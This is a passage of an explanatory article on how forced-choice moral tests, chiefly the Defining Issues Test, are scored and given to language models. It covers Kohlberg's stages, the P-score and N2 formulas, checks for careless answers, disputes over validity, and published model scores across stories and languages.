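# Measuring moral reasoning in AI models with ranking and forced-choice tests

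## What a forced-choice moral test is and why it is given to language models

In a forced-choice moral test, a respondent is given a moral problem and a fixed set of options, and must pick one or rank several. The options can be actions (report a colleague, keep quiet) or considerations that bear on a decision (the law, a promise, a life at risk). Psychologists built these tests for people. The best known is the Defining Issues Test, or DIT, which the American psychologist James Rest devised in the 1970s. Since 2023 researchers have also given it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

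Forced-choice tests appeal to testers because the answers contain no prose to mark. When asked an open moral question, a language model will usually write several fluent paragraphs, and the marker has to decide how much of the credit belongs to the reasoning and how much to the prose. A forced-choice test limits the model to an answer such as "item 7, then item 2".

Demand for such a measure has grown quickly. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models, and estimated that the literature doubled about every 14 months. Seven of those papers used an established psychological instrument.

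### One dilemma, three answer formats

Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist whose theory the DIT is based on, often used a story about a man named Heinz. Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist has discovered a drug that could save her. The drug costs $200 to make, and the druggist charges $2,000. Heinz can borrow only about $1,000. He asks to pay less or to pay later, but the druggist refuses, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Should he have done it?

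A tester can put that question to a model and let it write freely. A human reader, or a second language model with a scoring guide, then grades the text. This format records which considerations the model raises without help and how it ties them to a conclusion, but the grade depends on the grader, and perhaps on the length and polish of the answer. The text may also contain no choice. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes spot checks from an earlier benchmark in which five of six free-text completions by GPT-4, a model released in 2023, were balanced, with no explicit preference for either side.

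With a rating scale, the model gives numbers instead of writing an essay. The tester lists considerations, such as the wife's right to live, the law against theft and the risk of prison, and the model rates each one from 1 (no importance) to 5 (great importance). The ratings record how strongly the model endorses each consideration, but the model doesn't have to choose between them. It can give all of them a 5, in which case the tester learns nothing about its priorities.

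A forced-choice test requires the model to rank considerations by importance, so every respondent produces an order of priority that a program can score. The ranking does not show how much weight the model gives each consideration. Suppose one model would rate three considerations 5, 4 and 3, and another would rate them 3, 2 and 1. Their rankings would be identical, even though the second model gives its top consideration only as much weight as the first gives its lowest. A ranking also omits any consideration that the tester did not list.

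What a model writes about a moral dilemma can differ from what it chooses. Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* describes a study in which leading models reported feeling conflicted about hard ethical trade-offs and then made sweeping, decisive choices. A grader who read only the text would have recorded hesitation and missed the firm priorities that a count of the choices would have suggested.

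The Defining Issues Test (DIT) combines several question formats. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gave a version of it to seven models. Each model first chose an action or "can't decide", then rated 12 considerations, then ranked the four most important. The best-known DIT score uses only the ranking.

### Kohlberg's stages

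A tester needs a theory of what the considerations represent to turn a ranking of them into a score. In Kohlberg's theory, moral reasoning develops through six stages, which he grouped into three levels. The considerations in the table are illustrations because the DIT's own items are not freely available.

| Level | Stages | A consideration at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1: avoiding punishment. 2: serving one's own interests and trading favours | Is saving his wife worth a prison sentence to Heinz? |
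| Conventional | 3: keeping the approval of others. 4: upholding law, authority and social order | What would happen to the community if people broke the law whenever they were desperate? |
| Post-conventional | 5: principles of justice and individual rights, even against existing law. 6: universal ethical principles | Does a person's right to life come before another person's right to property? |

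The level depends on the reason given, not the verdict. Someone who argues that Heinz should not steal, because an inventor has a right to fair compensation, is reasoning at the post-conventional level, and so is someone who argues that he should steal because life matters more than property.

Kohlberg measured stages with a long interview in which people had to explain and defend their answers. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) recall in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* that Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT) began as a "quick and dirty" alternative that a machine could score. In the same population, the interview finds little Stage 5 reasoning and virtually no Stage 6, while the DIT finds that post-conventional reasoning is widespread.

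Narvaez and Bock (2002), in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*, attribute the gap to what each method demands. An interview measures only the reasoning people can put into words, whereas the DIT measures what they recognise when they read it. Narvaez and Bock's evidence includes Rest's 1973 dissertation. Rest asked people to restate statements typical of each stage and rank how convincing they were, then compared the results with interview scores. People understood statements from stages above the one they mostly used when speaking for themselves, and they preferred the highest stage they could understand. Preference for a stage's arguments came first, then comprehension, then the ability to produce them unaided.

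This argument for the DIT does not apply to language models. Fixed options help people who recognise a good reason but cannot put it into words, whereas language models easily produce fluent moral arguments. With models, the purpose of fixed options is to keep this fluency from affecting the score.

Kohlberg's ordering of the stages is disputed, and the dispute extends to any test that relies on it. Tanmay and colleagues list the criticisms that the theory favours individualistic cultures, has a gender bias and neglects intuition and emotion. Rest and colleagues accept part of the philosophers' case against it, in particular that Stage 6 presupposes an agreement on moral principles that philosophers have not reached. They replace the six stages with three "schemas", or general frameworks for thinking about a problem: personal interest (Stages 2 and 3), maintaining norms (Stage 4) and post-conventional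 (Stages 5 and 6). They also describe development as a gradual shift in how often a person uses each schema, rather than a climb from step to step. Stage 3 is conventional in Kohlberg's scheme, but the DIT groups it with self-interest because Stage 2 and Stage 3 items behave as a single factor in the test data. Rest and colleagues keep Kohlberg's claim that post-conventional thinking is more advanced than maintaining norms, and they mean this as a claim in ethics as well as in psychology.

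### Moral Foundations Theory

The main rival framework is Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham put forward. It traces morality to a set of innate intuitions: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation. Some versions add liberty/oppression. People differ in how much weight they give each foundation, so a test produces a profile, and no profile counts as more mature than another.

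Two instruments measure moral foundations. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 abstract items. In the wording reproduced in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), the first 15 items concern how far given considerations are "relevant to your thinking" when deciding whether something is right or wrong, and the other 15 are statements to agree or disagree with. Each of the Moral Foundations Vignettes describes a concrete violation of a foundation, such as mocking an injured stranger or cheating at cards, and the respondent judges how wrong the act is.

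A respondent who values fairness in the abstract should judge specific cases of cheating harshly. This link is moderate in people, but Nunes and colleagues found almost no link in 2024 when they gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one test of abstract values and another of specific cases. MINT Research Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that the models' answers on one test accounted for 1 to 10% of the variation on the other, compared with 17 to 38% in humans, although each model was about as consistent as people are within a single test. Both models are now several generations old, but the results still give a reason not to use a model's abstract ratings to predict its judgements of specific cases.

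Both instruments use ratings, but a tester can turn them into forced choices by pairing statements and making the model pick one. The format can affect how well a model does. MINT Research Lab reports that on MoralBench, a 2025 benchmark built on this theory, models that did well at agreeing or disagreeing with single statements often struggled to choose between two.

### Verdict, considerations and process

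A moral test might measure the verdict (whether Heinz should steal), the considerations the respondent treats as important, or the process that leads from those considerations to the verdict. Models can easily match on one of these and differ on another. Two models can both approve of the theft while one ranks the right to life first and the other ranks a husband's duty to his wife first. Two models can also reach the same ranking in different ways, one by comparing the considerations with the facts of the case and the other by favouring items with lofty wording.

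Most research has focused on verdicts. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, all but one evaluated models' verdicts, and 33 also elicited justifications. None investigated whether the justification a model gave was the real basis for its verdict.

DIT-style ranking measures which considerations a model treats as important, not the process of reasoning. Rest and colleagues do not claim to assess mental operations directly, because people can report the products of their thinking but not what generated them. MINT Research Lab's *lab overview* divides good moral reasoning into noticing what matters, connecting reasons to features of the case, turning reasons into verdicts, and keeping judgements coherent with one another. Ranking does not test the first of these, because the list of 12 ready-made considerations supplies most of what the model would need to notice. Snoswell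 and colleagues criticise nearly the whole field for using cases in which the morally relevant features are already picked out.

### Terms for judging a test

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. If a model given the same prompt ranks the right to life first on Monday and ninth on Tuesday, the test is unreliable for that model. The DIT is adequately reliable for people. Rest and colleagues report an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, which reaches 1 when all items move together) from the upper 0.70s to the low 0.80s, and about the same agreement when people retake the test. Testers can easily repeat a test on a model. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven instruments, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, five times each in Chinese and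 in English.

A test is valid to the extent that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of what it is meant to measure. If models score highly because they have memorised the answer key, the test could be perfectly reliable but not valid. Much of the evidence for the DIT's validity in humans concerns how scores rise with education. Level of education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores in large mixed samples, and students' scores rise substantially between their first and last years of college. Language models have no school years to compare, so the test's validity for them needs separate evidence.

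Unreliable answers can also make a test invalid. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes how GPT models seemed to show human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, such as saving more lives, but their answers turned out to be as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles.

A response style is a habit of answering that doesn't depend on content, such as rating every consideration 4 or 5. Researchers closely watch one style, socially desirable responding, which means choosing whatever makes a good impression. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) tries to limit it with forced choices between options of similar desirability. Verbosity is how much a model writes; one might answer the Heinz question in 40 words and another in 600. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, so that a model picks "the law forbids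 theft" when it comes first but not when it comes last. To average out the effects of position, Tanmay and colleagues showed each dilemma in 48 versions, combining eight orders of the considerations with all six orders of the three possible verdicts.

### What counts as a model's answer

A person who takes a test hands in one answer sheet. With a language model the tester has to decide what the answer is.

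A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Suppose the options are A (Heinz was right) and B (Heinz was wrong), and the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. A single sample may be either letter, while a hundred samples will contain roughly sixty As. The tester can also read the probabilities directly, though not every provider grants access to them. Tanmay and colleagues used a setting called temperature 0, which makes the model write its most probable token each time. The tester then sees A on every run, and would see the same result if the probability of A were 0.99.

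Rankings complicate matters, because each pick affects the next. The probability that a model ranks items 7, 2, 11 and 4 in that order is

P(7) × P(2 | 7) × P(11 | 7, 2) × P(4 | 7, 2, 11),

where the bar means "given that the model has already written". Twelve considerations allow 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 = 11,880 different top fours, far too many to inspect one by one, so the practical course is to let the model write out a ranking and to repeat the exercise. Many recent models also write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Any probability that the tester reads off at the end then depends on what that particular stretch of reasoning happened to contain.

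Researchers disagree about which scoring method is best. *GYROval* summarises work by Shen and colleagues, who gave the World Values Survey to ten models and found volatile answers under every scoring method. The most robust method was sequence perplexity, which measures how improbable the full wording of an option is under the model, whereas earlier researchers had favoured letting models write freely. Two studies can therefore report different answers from the same model to the same question even if neither has made a mistake.

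Three questions remain about these scores. The first is whether they are comparable, so that a higher score for one model than for another reflects a difference in moral priorities rather than answering habits. The second is whether they are stable when the tester repeats the test, reorders the options or rewords the story. If they are both comparable and stable, the third question is what they mean. A model that ranks principles above rules may be reasoning from principles, or it may have learned which items look best at the top of a list.

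## How the Defining Issues Test turns a ranking into a score

The DIT has two versions. Rest published DIT-1, which has six stories, including the Heinz dilemma, in 1974. The revised DIT-2 has five stories. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (*DIT2*, 1999) revised the test partly because it was dated. One story treated the Vietnam War as a current event, and one item called Asian Americans "Orientals". The task stayed the same, and the 1999 paper includes a complete sample story.

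### One story from start to finish

The sample story takes place in a village in northern India during a famine. Mustaq Singh's family is near starvation. A rich man in the village is hoarding food to sell later at a higher price, and Mustaq thinks about stealing some from the man's warehouse.

The respondent first decides what Mustaq should do. The sample form has a seven-point scale for this, from strongly in favour of taking the food to strongly against. The version that Tanmay and colleagues gave to language models instead offers a choice between acting, not acting and "can't decide". The decision earns no points, so someone who approves of the theft and someone who condemns it can get the same score. The share of "can't decide" answers is a separate measure of decisiveness.

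The respondent then rates 12 items for importance. Item 3 is whether the community's laws should be upheld, item 4 is whether Mustaq knows a good recipe for soup made from tree bark, and item 12 is whether laws are getting in the way of the most basic claim of any member of a society. Rest and colleagues deliberately kept the items short and cryptic so that respondents would supply the rest of the argument themselves. Their theory was that people give a high rating to an item that makes sense to them and fits their way of thinking, and pass over one that seems simplistic. On the human form, 1 means great importance and 5 means none. Tanmay and colleagues reversed the scale for language models.

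Finally, the respondent picks the most important item, then the second, third and fourth. The other eight get no rank.

The scoring key, which the respondent doesn't see, assigns most items to one of Kohlberg's stages. Some items belong to no stage. Meaningless items sound impressive but have no content. An example is item 8 in the famine story: "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" Scorers disregard anti-establishment items, which condemn tradition and the existing social order.

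### From four ranks to three scores

The P-score counts how much of the ranking goes to post-conventional items (Stages 5 and 6). First place is worth 4 points, second place 3, third place 2 and fourth place 1. For one story,

P = 10 × (4·S₁ + 3·S₂ + 2·S₃ + 1·S₄),

where S₁ is 1 if the item in first place is post-conventional and 0 if it is not, and so on down the ranking.

In an example from Tanmay and colleagues, a model ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9, in that order, and only items 12 and 3 are post-conventional. Item 12 earns 4 points and item 3 earns 2, so the P-score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60.

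The remaining ranks go into two other scores. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, calculate them with the same weights, one for each of the other two schemas: personal interest (Stages 2 and 3) and maintaining norms (Stage 4). Suppose that item 7 belongs to Stage 4 and item 9 to Stage 3. Then

- post-conventional: 10 × (4 + 2) = 60
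- maintaining norms: 10 × 3 = 30
- personal interest: 10 × 1 = 10

The four ranks are always worth 10 points in total, so the three scores add up to 100 unless the respondent ranks an item that belongs to none of the three groups. If item 9 were meaningless, for example, the scores would be 60, 30 and 0.

Because the total is fixed, one score can rise only if another falls. Psychologists call scores with this property ipsative. The P-score also doesn't show how the remaining points are divided. A respondent who ranked self-interested items second and fourth would also have a P-score of 60, with a personal interest score of 40 and a maintaining norms score of 0.

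The scorer adds up the post-conventional points from all the stories and converts the total to a percentage of the points available, called the P-score. Six stories are worth 60 points in total, so a respondent with 24 post-conventional points has a P-score of 40.

### The chance score and the ceiling

A respondent who ranked items at random would still earn points. If k of the 12 items are post-conventional, each of the four places has a k/12 chance of holding one. The average score is therefore

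10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × k/12 = 100k/12.

A random ranking scores 25 on average if three of a story's 12 items are post-conventional, and 33.3 if four are. The maximum score also depends on this count. A respondent with four post-conventional items can rank them in all four places and score 100, but with only three, another item must take fourth place, so the maximum is 10 × (4 + 3 + 2) = 90.

Tanmay and colleagues report that the Heinz, Prisoner and Newspaper stories have three post-conventional items each and that the others they used have four. If the remaining DIT-1 story, about a doctor, also has four, the full test has a maximum score of 95, the average of three 90s and three 100s, and a chance score of about 29. The maximum matches the range of 0 to 95 that Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) give for the P-score in *Alchemy and Beyond*.

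According to the surveys that Tanmay and colleagues cite, junior high school students have P-scores around 20 and senior high school students around 30. The younger students score below what random ranking would give because they prefer lower-stage items to post-conventional ones. A P-score of 30 could therefore come from a typical senior high school student or from someone who ranked the items at random.

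Random rankings produce scores with a standard deviation of more than 20 points on one story and about 9 points over six, enough for some random answer sheets to score as high as a college student's. Researchers can't identify random answers from the score alone, so the test needs separate checks for carelessness.

### The N2 score

The P-score discards most of the information a respondent gives. It ignores all 12 ratings and treats every item below Stage 5 alike. Rest and colleagues began to notice this problem when they re-examined a study of dental students who took the DIT before and after ethics teaching. About half of the students had moved from Stage 4 items to post-conventional ones, and their P-scores rose. The other half had moved from personal-interest items to Stage 4, which Kohlberg's theory also counts as development, but their P-scores hardly changed.

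The N2 score credits both kinds of change. It combines the P-score with a measure of how far the respondent separates high-stage items from low-stage ones:

N2 = P + 3G, rescaled,

G = (average rating of Stage 5 and 6 items − average rating of Stage 2 and 3 items) ÷ s,

where s is the standard deviation of the respondent's own ratings of those items, and a higher rating means greater importance. P comes only from the ranks and G only from the ratings. Ratings of Stage 4 items play no part. Rest and colleagues multiply G by 3 because it varies about a third as much as the ranking part, and they want the two parts to count equally. They then adjust the result to the mean and standard deviation of P-scores in a 1995 sample of 1,115 people, so an N2 score can't come from one answer sheet alone.

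Dividing by s removes some differences in response style. Suppose a story has four post-conventional and four personal-interest items. One respondent uses the whole scale, rating the first group 5, 5, 3, 3 and the second 3, 3, 1, 1. The averages are 4 and 2, so the gap is 2. The standard deviation s is 1.41, which makes G 1.41. Another respondent rates the groups 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4, 4, 3, 3. The gap and the standard deviation are both half as large, so G is still 1.41. The scores match because subtracting the averages removes the effect of rating everything high, and dividing by s then corrects for using a narrow part of the scale.

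The division also magnifies small differences. If a respondent rates seven of the eight items 4 and a single personal-interest item 3, the gap is just 0.25, but the standard deviation is so small that G comes to 0.76. That is more than half the value for the respondents who separated the items clearly. If all the ratings are the same, G is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Neither step corrects for a response style that depends on the items' content or wording. A respondent who gives high ratings to anything abstract will get a large G if the post-conventional items are the abstract ones.

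N2 and the P-score mostly agree, with correlations of about 0.95 in samples of around 1,000 people. Where they differ, N2 usually tracks education and teaching more closely. In four teaching studies with 502 participants, the paired t statistic for the change from before to after was 13.94 for N2 and 11.20 for P. Rest and colleagues had chosen N2 because it did best among dozens of formulas they tried on much the same data sets, so these results probably overstate its advantage somewhat. The P-score did slightly better at predicting attitudes to law and order, and Rest and colleagues still recommend it for questions specifically about post-conventional thinking.

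### Discarding careless answers

The DIT-2 paper describes four kinds of bad data and a check for each. DIT researchers have seen, for example, answer sheets with bubbles filled in to form a Christmas tree.

| Problem | What the DIT-2 check looks for | The sheet is discarded if |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Items rated above an item that the respondent ranked higher, weighted 4, 3, 2 or 1 by rank | the total over five stories is more than 200 (the maximum is 600) |
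| Missing answers | Blank ratings and ranks | more than three ratings are missing on each of two stories, or more than six ranks overall |
| Choosing by style | Points given to meaningless items in the ranking | the total is more than 10 |
| Failure to discriminate | 11 items on a story with the same rating | this happens on two or more stories |

The meaningless items are meant to catch respondents who choose items for their complex syntax or lofty sound. They do little to catch random answers, because a random ranker gives each one 10/12 of a point on average, or about 4 points across the test's five, well under the limit. Random answers have to be caught by the first check, which looks for disagreement between ratings and ranks.

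Rest and colleagues found the cutoffs by trial and error. They made bogus answer sheets, some from a table of random numbers, and looked for cutoffs that caught all the bogus sheets without weakening the trends in real data. The older, stricter checks discarded 46 of the 200 people in the 1999 study, including 58% of the ninth graders, while the new checks discarded 8. The new checks produced stronger correlations with education, apparently because they kept the young, low-scoring respondents in the sample.

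Checks that compare ratings with ranks may not work the same way on a language model. A person who fills in bubbles at random will usually produce ratings and ranks that disagree. A model writes its ranking after its ratings, with the ratings still in the text it is continuing, so it can produce agreement by listing its highest-rated items. A model that rates and ranks the first few items highest, regardless of their content, would also be consistent. In 2023 Tanmay and colleagues found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, often ranked the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 whatever their stage. They had stopped asking GPT-3 for ratings because it could not follow the full instructions, so they had no ratings to compare with the ranks.

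A current model can probably identify the sentence about "the epitome of eating" as nonsense. But it may still rank items that make sense higher when their wording is lofty, and it would then pass the check despite having the bias the check is meant to detect.

Missing answers should also be interpreted differently for models than for people. Rest and colleagues treat an incomplete answer sheet as a sign of poor motivation, so they distrust the answers it does contain. But models can skip a story for reasons unrelated to effort. Most of the models Tanmay and colleagues tried gave no response to the story about a doctor and a fatal dose of painkiller, presumably because of content filters. Google's PaLM-2 did not answer the Prisoner story, on which every other model scored poorly, so its average covered an easier set of stories than theirs.

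A tester must also decide what to discard. A bad answer sheet removes one person from a human sample, but a tester might discard a single run from a model and keep the rest. If the runs fail mainly under certain item orders, the remaining runs no longer balance those orders.

### How the test performs on people

The DIT's reliability figures treat each story as a unit. Ranks within a story constrain each other, since only one item can come first, so the usual item-by-item calculation of internal consistency doesn't apply. In the 1999 study, Cronbach's alpha was 0.76 for the P-score on DIT-1 and 0.81 for N2 on DIT-2. On a short form with three stories, alpha for the P-score falls to about 0.65. Among people who took both versions, N2 scores had a correlation of 0.79, which is about as high as the correlation when people take DIT-1 twice.

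Scores rose steeply with education in the same study.

| Group | Mean P-score (DIT-1) | Mean N2 score (DIT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| New college students | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| College seniors | 33.7 | 40.4 |
| Graduate and professional students | 53.9 | 53.3 |

P-scores vary widely within each group, with standard deviations of 10 to 14 points. The group labels are also imprecise. The 53 graduate students were 37 dentistry students, 13 students at a seminary and three doctoral students in moral philosophy. The college seniors averaged 33.7, well below the 40 to 46 that Tanmay and colleagues give for college students and average adults. A comparison between a language model and "a graduate student", for whom they give 53 to 63, is therefore imprecise too.

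Differences between groups could reflect who goes to college rather than what people learn there. Studies that follow the same people help separate the two. In one, the average P-score of 263 students rose from 35.8 in their first year to 45.8 in their last. A ten-year study also found gains, including among people who did not go to college. A review of more than 50 studies found that programmes built on discussing dilemmas also raised scores, with an average effect size of 0.41, against 0.09 for comparison groups.

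*Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest set of norms, based on 73,740 DIT-2 answer sheets from 2011 to 2020. Scores generally rose with education, but not consistently. Women had higher post-conventional and N2 scores than men at every education level and in every age group, whereas Rest and colleagues had found no significant sex difference in their sample of 200.

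The link with behaviour is weaker. One review found that 32 of 47 behavioural measures were statistically significantly related to DIT scores. In the ten-year study, the P-score correlated 0.32 with involvement in the community and 0.39 with civic responsibility, so it accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variation in each. Rest and colleagues also count occupational prestige as a prosocial measure, and it had a correlation of 0.38. That correlation is unsurprising, because the score also tracks education closely.

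### Politics and verbal ability

The best-known objection to the DIT is that it measures political ideology. The psychologist Nicholas Emler and colleagues argued in 1983 that, among adults, conventional and principled reasoning differ in political outlook. They wrote, in a sentence Rest and colleagues quote, that "moral reasoning and political attitude are by and large one and the same thing." On this view, a conservative who ranks social order first may understand the post-conventional items well but disagree with them, and the scoring key would record that disagreement as a lack of development.

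Rest and colleagues report that DIT scores typically correlate with political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.60. They regard this as a strength, because they think moral judgement shapes opinions on public issues. They reply to Emler that politics cannot account for the whole score. In the 1999 study, they asked people for their views on issues such as abortion, free speech and the rights of the accused. DIT-2 scores correlated 0.50 with support for civil liberties, and 0.51 after they controlled for religious fundamentalism and how liberal or conservative people said they were.

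This result shows that the DIT measures more than people's political self-description. It is weaker evidence that the extra part is not political, because ideology was measured with a single five-point question, which leaves out much of what a person believes, and the outcome was itself a set of political opinions. Irene Getz, who wrote the questionnaire on civil liberties, had selected its controversial items for how sharply they divided a group known for backing civil liberties from one that backed rights selectively. In *What does the DIT measure?*, a reply to a later paper by Emler, Thoma (1999) takes the middle position that political reasoning and moral judgement overlap but political identity does not explain DIT scores.

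Better evidence for the DIT comes from a test with no political content to agree with. People read a paragraph that made a moral argument, then chose which of four sentences best captured its gist. Rest and colleagues report that scores on this test correlated 0.67 with the P-score in a sample of 140 people. That correlation would be hard to explain if the DIT recorded only political preference.

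Another possible explanation is that both tests reward good readers. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, gave the DIT to adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability and found that they scored higher than college freshmen four to five years older. They concluded that the DIT was another way of measuring verbal ability. Rest and colleagues answered with older analyses that controlled for scores on a general ability test. DIT scores still correlated 0.51 with moral comprehension and 0.36 with political attitudes, though the samples were small. The objection is more serious for language models than for people, because training a language model most directly produces skill with words.

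### Can people fake a high score?

People should be unable to raise their DIT scores by pretending if the test measures a capacity, but should find it easy if the test measures a preference.

In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau asked Chinese junior high school students to answer the DIT as someone with high or low principles of justice would. The students who tried to fake high scores failed. Hau took this as support for Kohlberg's view that the test reflects how people think and not merely what they prefer.

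*Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* (Markoulis, 1989) reported the opposite conclusion with older participants. Seventy-five politically active students and graduates completed a measure of moral reasoning from their own political perspective and again from a contrasting one. Markoulis interpreted the results as supporting Emler.

The participants' ages may explain the disagreement. A 13-year-old who does not grasp what makes a post-conventional item different cannot pick it out, even when trying, while a politically active graduate understands the whole list and can answer as a radical or a conservative on request. Both results would then fit a score that depends on understanding up to a certain point and on preference beyond it. Emler's claim was about adults, so Hau's result does not refute it.

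Language models resemble the graduates more than the schoolchildren. A model that can explain each item can in principle rank the list however it has been instructed or trained to, so the schoolchildren's failure to fake high scores is not evidence that a model's score is hard to fake.

### Lind's Moral Judgment Test

The German psychologist Georg Lind also based his Moral Judgment Test on Kohlberg's theory, but he scored it differently. The test presents a dilemma, asks for the respondent's own view, and then asks for ratings of arguments at different stages on each side. The main score, C, is the share of the variation in a person's ratings explained by the arguments' stage, rather than the side they support or anything else.

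Suppose a respondent thinks Heinz was right to steal and rates four arguments from 1 to 5, with a principled and a self-interested argument for the theft and one of each against it. If the respondent rates both supporting arguments 5 and both opposing arguments 1, the ratings depend only on side, and C is 0. If the respondent rates both principled arguments 5 and both self-interested arguments 1, the ratings depend only on stage, and C is 100. If the principled and self-interested arguments get 5 and 3 on the supporting side and 3 and 1 on the opposing side, stage and side have equal weight, and C is 50.

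The DIT cannot make this distinction because it does not present matched arguments for and against the respondent's decision. Its items raise issues without defending either action at length. However, C does not depend on which stage the respondent prefers. Someone who consistently rated self-interested arguments 5 and principled ones 1 would also have a C of 100 but would score low on the DIT.

In the 1970s, Lind pointed out that the gap between people's ratings of high-stage and low-stage items widens from high school to college. Rest and colleagues credit him with the idea behind the rating half of the DIT's N2 score. They also calculated his C score from DIT answers and found that it did not improve on the P-score, but DIT items lack the opposing arguments that Lind's test includes.

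## What language models score on the Defining Issues Test

Published P-scores for language models range from 18 to 72, a wider spread than the one between junior high school students and graduate students. The scores depend on the study as well as the model, because researchers have used different test versions, stories and prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, scored 44 in one study and 59.4 in another.

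### ChatGPT on a short version

In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, Han (2023) gave ChatGPT the behavioural DIT, a shortened test with three of the original stories. These are the Heinz dilemma, a story about a school principal who considers stopping a controversial student newspaper, and one about a woman who must decide whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life. The respondent judges an action in each story and then answers eight questions about the most important reason for the decision. Each question has three options, one for each schema. The P-score is the percentage of the 24 questions on which the respondent picks the post-conventional option, so random answers would average 33.3.

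The May 2023 version of ChatGPT picked the post-conventional option 11 times, for a score of 45.83. Han compared this with the scores of 1,596 undergraduates, whose median was 50, and placed ChatGPT at the 40th percentile. One more post-conventional answer would have put ChatGPT at the median. Han ran the test only once, so it is unclear how often ChatGPT's answers would change between runs.

The score isn't directly comparable to P-scores from the full DIT. The undergraduates averaged 52.61 on the short version, while college students average 40 to 46 on the full test in the surveys that Tanmay and colleagues cite.

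Han also tried to change ChatGPT's answer to the escaped prisoner story. ChatGPT had recommended reporting the prisoner, for reasons such as upholding the law. Han asked it to draw moral lessons from Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and then reconsider the story in light of them. ChatGPT reversed its recommendation and gave post-conventional reasons. Han interprets this as a sign of flexible moral learning. But Han had told ChatGPT to apply the letter's lessons, and a model that was simply following instructions would have done the same.

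### Seven models and nine stories

Tanmay and colleagues used five of the six DIT-1 stories and wrote four new ones, partly to cover more cultures and partly to include stories that could not have been in the models' training data. In the new stories, Timmy must choose between attending a friend's wedding and fixing an urgent software bug, Rajesh considers hiding his meat-eating from vegetarian neighbours, Monica considers giving a friend first authorship of a paper, and the country of Auroria decides whether to share its inventions with a poor neighbour. The researchers assigned the new items to Kohlberg's stages themselves and rewrote those they could not agree on.

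GPT-3 averaged 29.84, slightly below the chance score of 30.56. GPT-4 had the highest average, 55.68. The models in between, from lowest to highest, were GPT-3.5, the July 2023 version of ChatGPT, Google's PaLM-2, Meta's Llama2-Chat and the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. Newer models generally scored higher, but the older version of ChatGPT scored above the newer one.

The scores behind these averages differ widely between stories. The same team, publishing as Khandelwal and colleagues, later reported three models' English scores for each story.

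| Story | Chance | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 25.0 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 64.0 |
| Student (occupying a building in protest) | 33.3 | 55.8 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| Newspaper | 25.0 | 53.3 | 47.7 | 87.1 |
| Webster (hiring a minority applicant in a biased town) | 33.3 | 22.1 | 28.1 | 39.8 |
| Prisoner | 25.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 30.7 |
| Timmy (new) | 33.3 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Rajesh (new) | 33.3 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 41.2 |
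| Monica (new) | 33.3 | 46.0 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| Auroria (new) | 33.3 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 50.3 |
| Average | 30.6 | 48.1 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

GPT-4 scored within three points of the maximum of 90 on the Newspaper story but only about six points above chance on the Prisoner story. ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat scored below chance on both the Prisoner and Webster stories. All the models answered that the minority applicant in the Webster story should get the job, but they ranked personal-interest items highly. On the Prisoner story, they ranked items about maintaining norms highly.

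GPT-4's lead also depends on which stories are included. On the five original stories, GPT-4 averages 55.6, ChatGPT 39.6 and Llama2-Chat 38.4. On the four new stories, GPT-4 averages 55.8, below ChatGPT at 58.7 and Llama2-Chat at 62.0. GPT-4 may have seen more of the original test in training, or the new stories may suit the other two models better. Human norms for the new stories would help to settle this, but none exist.

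Tanmay and colleagues place every model except GPT-3 and GPT-4 at the level of an average adult or college student, for whom the norm is 40 to 46. If only the original stories count, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat fall just short of that range. They reach it only when their scores include other stories, which the people whose scores set the norms never answered.

### The same stories in other languages

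Khandelwal and colleagues translated the nine stories into Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili with Google Translate and had native speakers check the translations. They tested ChatGPT, Llama2-Chat and GPT-4, again with 48 prompt versions per story, and translated the answers back into English for scoring.

| Language | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1 | 48.9 | 55.7 |
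| Spanish | 51.2 | 40.7 | 54.1 |
| Russian | 42.3 | 40.6 | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 45.3 | 36.2 | 49.4 |
| Swahili | 39.1 | 30.3 | 47.4 |
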